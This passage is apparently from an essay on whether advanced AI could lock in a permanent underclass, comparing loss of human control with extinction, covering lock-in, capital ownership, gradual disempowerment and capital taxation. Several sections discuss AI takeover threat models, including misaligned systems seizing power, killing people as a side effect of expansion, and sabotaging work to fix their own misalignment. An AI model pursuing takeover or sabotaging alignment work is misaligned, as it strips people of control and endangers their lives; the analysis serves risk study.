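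Even when people notice democracy declining, they often fail to stop it. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and research finding that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once such a decline has begun. The true share may be higher, because declines that people stop early may never be counted. But most of those populations still did work that their rulers needed, and people might lose that leverage if advanced AI could do the work instead.

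The bargaining model suggests that workers who expect to lose their leverage would do better to demand things that are hard to take back while they still have it, such as shares in their own names or constitutional limits on who can command automated forces. A promise of future payments would be worth very little, because once workers have permanently lost the ability to threaten the rich, nothing will force the rich to keep that promise.

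## Whether such an order would last

People who call an underclass "permanent" may mean very different lengths of time. It could last a lifetime, so that someone who is forty when wages collapse never gets another chance. It could last for generations, as serfdom did. Or it could last indefinitely. Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in, a state of affairs that, once reached, has almost no chance of changing for a very long time.

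For an order to have an even chance of lasting 80 years, the risk of it being overturned in any one year must be below about 0.9 percent. For 300 years, the yearly risk must be below 0.23 percent, and for a million years, it must be below one in 1.4 million. Many regimes have lasted a lifetime and some have lasted for centuries, so an unjust order could do the same without help from AI. Nothing people have built has lasted a million years, and the case that an order could last that long depends on what AI would change.

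### How AI could keep an order from changing

Holden Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in history, but he considers lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) develops the idea in much more detail.

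Past governments fell because foreign powers invaded them, their leaders died, new technologies favoured people with different values, or their own supporters rebelled. Hitler's Reich, which was supposed to last a thousand years, lasted 12. AI that could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person might remove most of these causes.

The founders of an order can already write down what they want, but they can't write rules for cases they never considered. An AI system that had learned their goals in detail could judge new cases for as long as it existed. Keeping several copies would protect it from damage and error. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, and the system follows the majority, the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.03 percent. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001 percent. Copies stored in many places would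 survive anything short of a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack.

Loyal enforcement would probably make a bigger difference, since AI systems that shared a ruler's goals would not desert as human troops might. But these systems would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution in charge could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested version, put important decisions to a vote of many copies, and have fresh copies check the experienced ones. If a particular argument kept changing the systems' minds, the institution could keep it from them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

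Succession crises might end too, because AI systems don't age and medicine might stop human rulers from ageing. It is unclear how much longer this would make such an order last. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which they also cite, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

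Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an order with these advantages could last for at least millions of years, though they don't claim that this is likely. They assume that one institution has unchallenged economic and military dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up, and that people can build AI systems that reliably share the institution's goals. Building such systems would be easier for a dominant institution than for a company in a race, because the institution could ban rival systems and take as long as it liked to test its own.

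Rulers might want such stability for ordinary reasons. If AI speeds up wars and shifts of power, they may need a far more stable world just to keep their position until they die of old age. Once they had achieved that, extending it by a few centuries might take little extra effort. Even a small yearly risk also adds up over time. If the world had a 0.1 percent chance each year of falling into an order that nobody could undo, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years would be 63 percent. The yearly chance could fall, though, if people took lasting precautions against such orders.

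The same methods that could keep an underclass in place could also protect free elections or a basic income for everyone. They would mainly help whoever was in charge when they became available.

### Trusts, wars and wasteful heirs

Rich families could try something similar on a smaller scale. Trusts can protect a fortune from the people who inherit it, and Tait argues in *Inheriting Privilege* that they preserve family wealth in ways no other kind of transfer can. For centuries, the common law's rule against perpetuities limited such trusts to roughly the lifetime of somebody already living plus 21 years. Many American states have now dropped or greatly extended that limit, and Kades (2024) warns in *Of Piketty and Perpetuities* that perpetual trusts could create a nobility of families with ever-growing inherited wealth.

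Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel point out that this rule would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. A foundation that earned 20 percent and spent 5 percent would double in size about every five years.

Wasteful heirs and wars have often broken up fortunes. The New Republic's *In Praise of the Idle Rich Wastrel* presents wasteful heirs as the hope for dispersing wealth if governments can't raise taxes. A Project Syndicate column on Piketty notes that, in his account, even world wars and revolutions hold back plutocracy only for a time. Trammell and Patel think both checks could disappear if AI made the world more stable and gave people firmer control over their heirs' spending.

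But a trust lasts only as long as the courts enforce it. A legislature can tax trusts, break them up or repeal the law they depend on. Trusts could keep a family rich for generations under a friendly government, but they couldn't preserve its position after the political order ended. It is also far from certain that AI would make war rarer, and a war might be very dangerous for the owners.

### Would the owners keep their place?

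The argument so far assumes that the people who own the machines stay in charge of them, which several critics find the least believable part. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, thinks it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but remains subject to human control and the property laws of 2025. He considers it more realistic that such AI would escape control. If it didn't, he would expect growing abundance to considerably change how people think about property.

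Zvi Mowshowitz develops the objection in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel. He agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, but he doubts several premises that they leave unstated: that people will go on owning most of the capital, that they will make sensible decisions about it even though machines can outthink them, and that everyone will respect private property without limit, even when somebody owns a galaxy.

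Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would have trouble doing business if they couldn't own property. If they could, he expects the ones that invested best to end up with nearly all the capital, even if nobody took anything from human owners. His worry about banning AI ownership seems exaggerated, because software already trades on behalf of companies without owning what it buys, and an AI agent could do the same. But he is right that granting AI systems property rights would put human ownership at risk.

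He also doubts that extreme inequality would escape political intervention. He would expect voters to redistribute wealth on a massive scale if they kept control, and whoever had real power to decide who owned what if they lost it. Either way, owning shares in 2026 would not guarantee much later.

Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, pictures society as a pyramid. Machines do the work at the bottom, the state holds the weapons at the top, and between them is a thin layer of shareholders whom neither needs. Governments today have a good reason not to seize businesses, because the people who run them would stop working so hard, but obedient AI would work as it did before the seizure. Borretti expects that in a serious war the state would arrest any owners who got in its way and take their assets.

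He then expects government officials to lose power as well. People need sleep and have only a fraction of the information available to the machines. A state that left military decisions to AI could therefore counter-attack before its rival's leaders woke up. As states copied the winners, human leaders would have only a ceremonial role.

The argument about shareholders is strong, because their wealth consists of legal claims that are worth little if the state won't enforce them. But it holds only if the state rather than the owners controls the machines, and the owners haven't taken over the state. Even if Borretti is right, people at the bottom would gain nothing when officials replaced shareholders. His prediction about the officials also depends on military competition being too fierce for any government to keep a veto over its machines. Governments sometimes accept slower decisions to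 keep control, as when they require a human order to launch nuclear weapons.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that the owners would lose their position even if nobody confiscated anything. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor force, in many countries without violence. Most of the growth was in new firms that the landowners didn't own. Many started with a small loan and expanded by reinvesting their profits, so they hardly needed the landowners' money.

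Landowners could take nearly everything a tenant farmer produced above bare survival, because they knew what each field would yield. They couldn't do this to industrialists, who knew far better than they did what a factory on a given site would earn. Millidge expects human investors to have the same trouble with businesses run by AI. Some of the gains would go to the AI systems, which could then invest them. If the original owners lost 1 percent of their share in every round of growth, they would have half of it left after 69 rounds and a tenth after 229. If they lost half of their share in every round, they would have less than 1 percent of it left after seven.

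They might also lose control before they lost ownership, since managers usually know much more about a company than its shareholders do. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, made a similar point to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, saying that kings began by owning everything and ended up as figureheads.

However, the industrialists who displaced the aristocracy could keep what they earned, and AI systems could displace human owners in the same way only if they could keep their earnings too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that competition wouldn't require this, because an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds. Millidge himself sees little direct economic reason to build independent AI agents, and thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies gradually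 giving their systems more freedom. Without independent AI agents, new forms of capital would replace some rich people with others, and most people would be no better off.

### The six claims of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make the most systematic case that nobody would stay in charge. They build it from six claims.

Accounts of gradual decline assume that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts predict the same loss everywhere and ignore how much such systems differ from place to place. He thinks the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security may help it absorb job losses, while China's Communist Party can control the use of AI more tightly than the American government does. The world could then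 contain several orders, and people might keep much more control in some than in others. This makes a worldwide and permanent loss less likely, unless one bloc outgrows the rest and imposes its arrangements on them.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that people keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought. In culture, for example, an ideology that taught its followers to stop working or to die would soon run out of followers to spread it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which disputes much of the paper, accepts that this constraint would disappear if machines did the work. The best objection is that being needed did not protect enslaved people, and Norway's handling of its oil money suggests that people can sometimes be protected without being needed. Deliberate control may therefore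 matter more than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, although no society has yet had to rely on it alone.

Their third claim is that people lose both kinds of influence as the systems depend less on people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that humanity as a whole need not lose any income when people's wages disappear. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, companies can quickly produce more AI workers, and competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax those wages heavily. On this view, the economic argument leads to a few people holding extreme power rather than everyone losing it. That is a serious problem for the claim that humanity would lose control, but supports the fear of an underclass.

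The fourth claim is that some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively, for instance by designing apps that exploit psychological weaknesses. The post's answer is that people who fall for such products will visibly do badly, while others will do well and be imitated. This may be true of harms that show up quickly, but it is less reassuring about slow ones, since cigarettes stayed popular for decades after researchers linked them to cancer.

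The fifth is that a loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, as when companies turn profits into political influence. Jedlička objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. Technological upheavals have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites' attacks on power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which was partly about AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people it has displaced. Fear of the future alone could start this conflict, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

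Jedlička is probably right that people would resist losing power. But resistance can fail, and he accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to contain any revolt. A violent conflict could even speed up the loss of control, because governments at war might hand more decisions to machines. Jedlička's critique is a good reason to expect a more turbulent and varied future, but ordinary people would not necessarily win.

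The final claim is that these changes would probably disempower humanity as a whole, perhaps to the point where people could not survive. It is hard to see how this would happen to the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose power, and that such a small group should be able to agree on how to prevent it. Because the process is gradual, people would also have time to understand the problem and could use AI to help solve it.

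Time to respond is useful only if people use it. Several heads of AI companies have warned that the technology could be catastrophic while racing to build it. Governments may also become worse at planning ahead. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a process in which urgent, emotive issues crowd out slow ones, and experts on long-term risks leave because they can never finish their work, until after a few decades their institutions no longer know how to do that work. Leaders would have a much stronger motive to act if they were about to lose power themselves than if only other people were, so the objection is much more reassuring for the elite than for everyone else.

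### Three end states

Depending on which of these arguments are right, events could lead to three quite different end states.

| End state | Whom AI systems obey | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Owners keep control | The small group that owns or commands them | The group avoids destroying itself, resists outside rivals and refuses to share power |
| AI systems hold control | Nobody, or people who no longer check what they do | Human leaders can't or won't take decisions back |
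| Control is broadly recovered | Institutions that answer to most people | People act while they can still enforce their demands, and no group seizes control later |

There would be a permanent underclass in the usual sense, with some people permanently above others, only if owners kept control. The owners could be shareholders or officials who had taken the shareholders' place. Their AI would have to be aligned, reliably doing what they wanted. They would also have to keep refusing to share power, though they might share a lot of wealth. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could make everyone rich by today's standards. Automated police that obeyed the owners, along with ordinary political luck, might preserve such an order for a lifetime. To last indefinitely, it would need something close to the dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and a group of rival owners would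 not be one.

If AI systems held control, the billionaires would lose their power too. This could happen because the systems had goals nobody intended, or because competition pushed people to hand decisions to systems that obeyed them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats the loss of control through competition as the default if nothing worse happens first, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. The guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that such a loss is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Neither judgement rests on data, but the lower estimate is better argued, because people whose AI obeys and informs them could still change course.

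The same post describes how they might fail to. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete for users. People come to accept that AI systems spend part of the world's resources on aims of their own, and many choose models that play down where this is heading. Those who object use AI less, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. For this to continue, the systems would have to stay slightly misaligned for years, even while millions of them worked on fixing the misalignment much faster than people could. They might succeed, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the outcome would look more like an ordinary AI takeover.

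People could recover control most easily if voters still had some political power after wages collapsed. Millidge thinks human political power will outlast human economic power and welfare states will redistribute a good deal of the new wealth. Recovery would be much harder once a small group had automated forces that obeyed nobody else. If AI systems held control, recovery would probably require their consent.

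A recovery would also need protection against the next attempt to seize power. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except through a few processes that people have approved in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

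## How the loss of control compares with extinction

Philosophers compare a permanent loss of control with extinction by asking how much of humanity's long-term potential each would destroy. The worst losses of control would destroy nearly all of that potential, although extinction sounds worse because the members of a permanent underclass would at least be alive. A loss of control could also be much more likely than extinction.

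### When an underclass would be an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and extinction is one form of it. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) also includes outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" what intelligent life from Earth could become. He calls a disaster endurable if its victims can recover, and terminal if it kills them or leaves them irreversibly unable to live the sort of life they aspire to. He gives a people's permanent enslavement as an example of a terminal outcome for them. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity, though terminal for many of its victims. One of his existential scenarios closely resembles permanent rule by owners, with a small group controlling the first superintelligence, choosing its goals and shaping the whole future around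 the group's peculiar values.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorts existential risks into four classes. Humanity might die out early. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, which means close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that are feasible. It might reach maturity in good shape but later ruin its prospects. Or it might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", achieving only a small part of the value it could have had, with no feasible way to fix this. A permanent underclass could be a flawed future of this kind, depending on what one considers valuable.

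*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives a simpler list: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form. Such a dystopia can arise without a tyrant. In an example from Shortform's summary of the book, competition to cut costs leaves most people in bleak conditions on extremely low wages, although hardly anyone wants this.

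*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse. Humanity is permanently disempowered if it loses its influence over where civilisation is going and has no realistic way of getting it back, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. Each endpoint needs separate evidence. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why every scattered population would die, while someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why nobody could ever reverse it. The paper leaves open how influence is divided among people, so it's unclear whether permanent rule by a few human owners would count as disempowerment.

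A locked-in underclass would clearly be an existential catastrophe if its members lived in misery for as long as humanity lasted, or if the owners spent nearly all the resources of the future on something worthless. It would not be one if it ended after a few centuries, however terrible those were. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists mass unemployment among the catastrophes that societies can eventually recover from, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential ones.

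The hardest case to classify is a future in which everyone lives well under the wise control of a few people or machines. In its profile of the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia. Such a future would meet Bostrom's or Ord's definition only if losing control over one's own life removed most of what makes the future good. Few people would say that it removes that much. Many might say that it removes a fifth, which would be an enormous loss but not an existential catastrophe.

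### How likely each outcome is

Most published estimates combine the two outcomes. The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in 2023. In response to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. An estimate of 5 percent could be almost entirely for extinction or for disempowerment.

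The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent from an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the question before the event. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced a lot since 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the original question. The median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The models' answers vary far less than those of human experts, but the models were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement adds little evidence.

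Individual insiders have given much higher numbers. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Other well-known estimates are vaguer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could mean extinction, tyranny or a terrible war.

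The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked experts to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years.

| Progress in AI by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Extinction within five years would count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster must think sudden extinction is no likelier than these figures. It should be less likely, because some people might survive and rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total existential risk as a sum of two parts:

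P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that, after a catastrophe, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and Q is 90 percent, the chance that a catastrophe leads to one of these outcomes is only 1 percent. A gradual loss of control could permanently disempower people without a catastrophe. That risk is separate from the 1 percent, and surveys about mass death don't measure it.

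*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is the most detailed attempt to separate death from loss of control. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and estimates a 25 percent chance that the takeover kills everybody within 300 years.

Greenblatt argues that even a very slight concern for people might be enough for AI systems to keep them alive, because sparing them would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Systems that didn't care about people at all would probably kill them as a side effect of that expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent, and adds 4 percent for systems that actively want to kill people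 and 5 percent for deaths during the takeover itself. If people did not go extinct, he would still expect about 35 percent of them to die, which brings expected deaths to roughly half of humanity.

Greenblatt describes his post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and his result depends heavily on a guess that AI systems would probably have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. A commenter under the post put the chance of this at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction the most likely result of a takeover. By Greenblatt's estimate, a 10 percent chance of takeover would mean a 2.5 percent chance of extinction and a 7.5 percent chance that people survive without control.

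In a rough exercise published by the funder Open Philanthropy, Freitas Groff (2023) used past events that resemble an AI takeover to set starting odds. The share of control over the world that he expected AI to gain was far higher than the chance he gave to extinction.

None of these estimates covers an underclass ruled by human owners whose AI obeys them. The closest figure is from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who see a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Authoritarian governments often fall, so the chance of a permanent loss must be lower. It still seems reasonable to think that a lasting loss of control is more likely than extinction, though nobody knows how much more likely. People could lose control to owners, officials or machines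 and survive, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would usually have to take control first.

### Harm, recovery and remedies

For the eight billion people now alive, extinction would be far worse than most versions of an underclass. Extinction would cut short their lives and their children's, whereas in an underclass they might be richer than they are today. The exception is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs and many might die early.

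Better medicine could make both extinction and the loss of control worse for people alive today. Bostrom argues that once people can repair their bodies indefinitely, or exist as software, the amount of life available to them depends on the resources they control. Extinction could then take thousands of years of life from someone alive today, rather than decades. A person with a tiny allowance might also get much less life than an owner, so being poor could become similar to dying early.

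Extinction does the most harm by preventing future generations from existing. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the two wars differed from each other much more than the first differed from peace, because survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last a billion years. If Earth supported a billion people for that long, each living for a century, there would be 10 million billion future lives. An underclass need not prevent any of those lives, though it could make them worse. If the owners also controlled space and left it empty, the loss could approach that of extinction.

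Extinction differs from a loss of control in the chance of recovery. After extinction, another intelligent species might eventually evolve on Earth, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and that species might not share much of what people value. A human underclass could still escape one day, unless AI made the yearly chance of escape close to zero.

People could also learn from a partial loss of control. Ord points out in an interview with the writer Andy Fitch that humanity usually improves things by trial and error, which is impossible with a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. If one country's workers lost their leverage and were then badly treated, other countries could see it and respond.

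Both problems are easier to address before AI becomes very powerful, but the politics differ. Hardly anyone would gain from extinction, so even rivals have a reason to cooperate. But a single reckless developer might be enough to cause it, so the 2025 proposal for an international agreement calls for coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. A single country can do more on its own to protect its citizens' control, for instance by giving them shares or limiting who commands its security forces. But those measures take something away from powerful people who would benefit from an underclass, so organised opposition is likely.

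### A worked comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that a future in which most people keep control is worth 100 points and extinction is worth nothing. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and a separate 30 percent chance of a permanent loss of control that removes a fifth of the value. The expected loss is 5 points from extinction (5 percent of 100) and 6 points from loss of control (30 percent of 20), so with these numbers loss of control is a slightly bigger problem than extinction.

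The answer is very sensitive to how bad the loss of control would be.

| Share of value lost with control | Expected loss in points | Compared with 5 points for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | Less than a third |
| 16.7% | 5 | Equal |
| 20% | 6 | A fifth more |
| 50% | 15 | Three times as much |
| 90% | 27 | More than five times as much |
| 120% | 36 | More than seven times as much |

A loss of more than 100 percent means a future worse than no future. Grey and Segerie describe such futures, including digital slavery in which trillions of artificial minds work in terrible conditions.

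To match the expected loss from extinction, loss of control would have to destroy a share of the future's value equal to the chance of extinction divided by the chance of losing control, here 5/30. If losing control were only 10 percent likely, that share would rise to half. How long the loss lasts matters just as much. If an order removed a fifth of the value for 1,000 years of a million-year future, it would remove 0.02 percent of the future's total value. At a 30 percent chance, the expected loss would be 0.006 percent, about a thousandth of that from extinction. On this reckoning, the comparison depends almost entirely on whether the underclass is permanent.

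Which problem is better to work on depends on how much effort would reduce each risk, as well as on which problem is bigger. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point prevents five times as much expected loss as cutting the chance of losing control by the same amount. Work on control is therefore the better choice only if the same effort reduces the chance of losing control by more than five times as many percentage points. That could easily be true if few people are working on it, but this needs evidence.

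Bostrom suggests a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Applied strictly, the rule would give no weight to the 6 points in this example, because losing a fifth of the value is not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom does not claim that the rule always holds, and the example is a good reason not to apply it mechanically, since a very large and likely loss can matter more than an unlikely total one.

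### How the ranking depends on ethics

Adding up the wellbeing lost in each case fits most naturally with total views, which judge an outcome by the combined wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On these views the size of the future matters most, and extinction would eliminate all of it. Reducing people to an underclass would be comparably bad only if it made life much worse for a very long time or prevented most possible future lives.

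Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that failing to create happy people harms no one. On these views, extinction is terrible mainly because it kills people who are already alive, and the loss of the billions of years that would have followed does not count. Becoming an underclass would be a much smaller loss if people alive today stayed comfortable, so extinction would usually still rank as worse.

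That changes if misery counts against creating a person while happiness doesn't count in favour. Many people find this view attractive because it seems wrong to create someone who will only suffer, but not wrong to remain childless. A permanent underclass with even a few lives not worth living could then be worse than having no later generations. Ord (2020, Appendix B) argues that person-affecting views often have implausible implications, particularly about lives of suffering, and concludes that preventing extinction matters greatly even if some theories imply otherwise.

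Inequality itself is a greater loss under views that give priority to the worst off. Suppose four people each have a wellbeing of 100. If three of them fall to 25 and the fourth rises to 325, the total is unchanged, so there is no loss under a total view. One simple way to give extra weight to the badly off is to take the square root of each person's wellbeing before adding. The sum then falls from 40 to about 33, a loss of 17 percent. In the worked comparison, a loss of that size would be just enough to make a permanent underclass worse in expectation than extinction. But the weighting does not make an unequal world worse than an empty one unless some lives in it are worse than nothing.

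People who regard domination as a grave wrong may object to putting it on this scale at all. In their view, a comfortable life at the mercy of an owner is a serious injustice, even if nobody living it ever feels unhappy. It can still be compared with death by asking what risk of dying someone would accept to escape it. A person who would accept at most a 1 in 5 chance of death values a dominated life at four-fifths of a free one. Slaves who ran away often risked their lives, and some people would accept a very high risk of death to avoid slavery. Far fewer would accept that risk to escape dependence on a generous basic income that someone else could cancel.

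The comparison changes again if ethics is based on shared human projects. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast common project, which includes making society more just. Extinction would end that project. With a permanent underclass, science and art could continue, but there would be no hope of a more just society, and most people would have no say in what came next.

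### How one outcome could lead to the other

A loss of control could end in extinction. People who no longer direct the economy can't stop it from using up the land, energy or air they need, and the industrial expansion Greenblatt describes is an extreme case of this. A milder loss could also make the world more dangerous. Ord treats mass unemployment caused by AI as a risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity directly but makes other threats harder to handle. Desperate governments might adopt radical policies or turn on each other. Ord guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk.

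Disasters could also cost people their control. After a deadly attack or accident involving AI, frightened voters might accept emergency powers that never expire.

Some precautions would help with both dangers. Tests that reveal whom an AI system really obeys could expose a system pursuing its own goals as well as one secretly loyal to a company's chief executive. But making AI reliably obedient would remove the main cause of an AI takeover while giving owners the loyal police and managers they would need to ignore everyone else.

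Reducing the risk of extinction conflicts most sharply with reducing the risk of a permanent loss of control when it comes to centralising AI development. If dozens of companies race to build superintelligence, one of them may neglect safety and lose control of it. A single secure project would reduce that danger, but whoever ran it could end up ruling the world. Suppose centralisation cut the chance of extinction from 5 to 3 percent but raised the chance of a permanent loss of control from 30 to 45 percent. If losing control removes a fifth of the future's value, centralising gains 2 percentage points of expected value from the lower extinction risk but loses 3 from the higher risk of losing control, so it does more harm than good. If losing control removes only a tenth, the loss is 1.5 points and centralising is worthwhile.

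Spreading the technology widely has the opposite drawback. Bostrom imagines a discovery that gives huge numbers of people the power to cause mass destruction, with no effective defence. Somebody would use it if the population were large enough. An agreement to halt the development of superintelligence might avoid both problems for a time, because employers would still need workers and no project would gain a decisive lead. But someone would have to enforce it everywhere, perhaps for decades. Ord worries that institutions determined never to fail might overreach and damage humanity's potential in a different way.

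### Does one concern distract from the other?

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of effective altruism argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening, and from research and regulation on discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has increasingly focused on AI. If workers have leverage only until AI can replace them, the distraction could also make them less likely to organise in time to keep control over their economic lives.

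A newer complaint is the opposite, that extinction may now get too little attention. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) writes that people who care most about the very distant future have shifted towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power. She suggests that they may be responding to better prospects for aligning AI, faster progress and worries about American government. She also finds sociological reasons plausible, and is unsure how much the shift should change anyone's mind. If the shift is partly fashion, extinction could be losing attention for no good reason.

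The available survey evidence gives little sign that experts' concern about either risk has displaced concern about the other. In the survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and dangerous AI capabilities with 21.6 percent. The survey did not track how these views changed or where money went, so it can't rule out competition for funding or for politicians' time.

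Greenblatt gives a practical reason not to make too much of the difference between loss of control and extinction. He thinks it should hardly affect anyone's plans whether a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths, because either would be a disaster people should try to prevent. This is persuasive for a takeover by machines, but it doesn't apply to an underclass created by owners whose AI works exactly as they intend. Making AI safer for its owners would not protect anyone else from them.

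## What a capital tax would do before and after full automation

A capital tax can help people who own little by funding an income for them and by shifting ownership of the machines towards them. Trammell and Patel want a high and progressive capital tax for both reasons. While production still needs workers, however, the tax can lower wages. After full automation there are no wages to lower, but the tax slows the growth of the whole economy.

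### The theory that capital should go untaxed

For decades, the best-known result in this field was that governments should eventually stop taxing capital. Kenneth Judd published one version in 1985 and Christophe Chamley another in 1986. In Judd's model, capitalists live on their investments, workers spend everything they earn, and the government taxes capital to pay transfers to the workers. Judd concluded that the tax should fall to zero in the long run, even if the government cares only about workers.

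The usual explanation is that savers insist on a fixed return. Suppose they invest only if they can keep 4 percent a year. If the government takes half of all investment income, they invest less until capital is scarce enough to earn 8 percent before tax, and workers earn less because they have fewer machines. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (2022) describes this as a common but not universally accepted interpretation. In its own model, savers respond less strongly because families move up and down the wealth distribution, and the response becomes unlimited only if mobility is zero. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a capital tax against a fixed class, because that is when the tax might shrink capital most.

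Another explanation relies on compounding. At a 5 percent return, $1 saved for 30 years grows to $4.32. A 30 percent tax on the return reduces that to $2.81, which is 35 percent less. Over 60 years the loss is 58 percent. A constant capital tax therefore works like a tax on spending that rises the longer people wait to spend, and such a tax is hard to justify.

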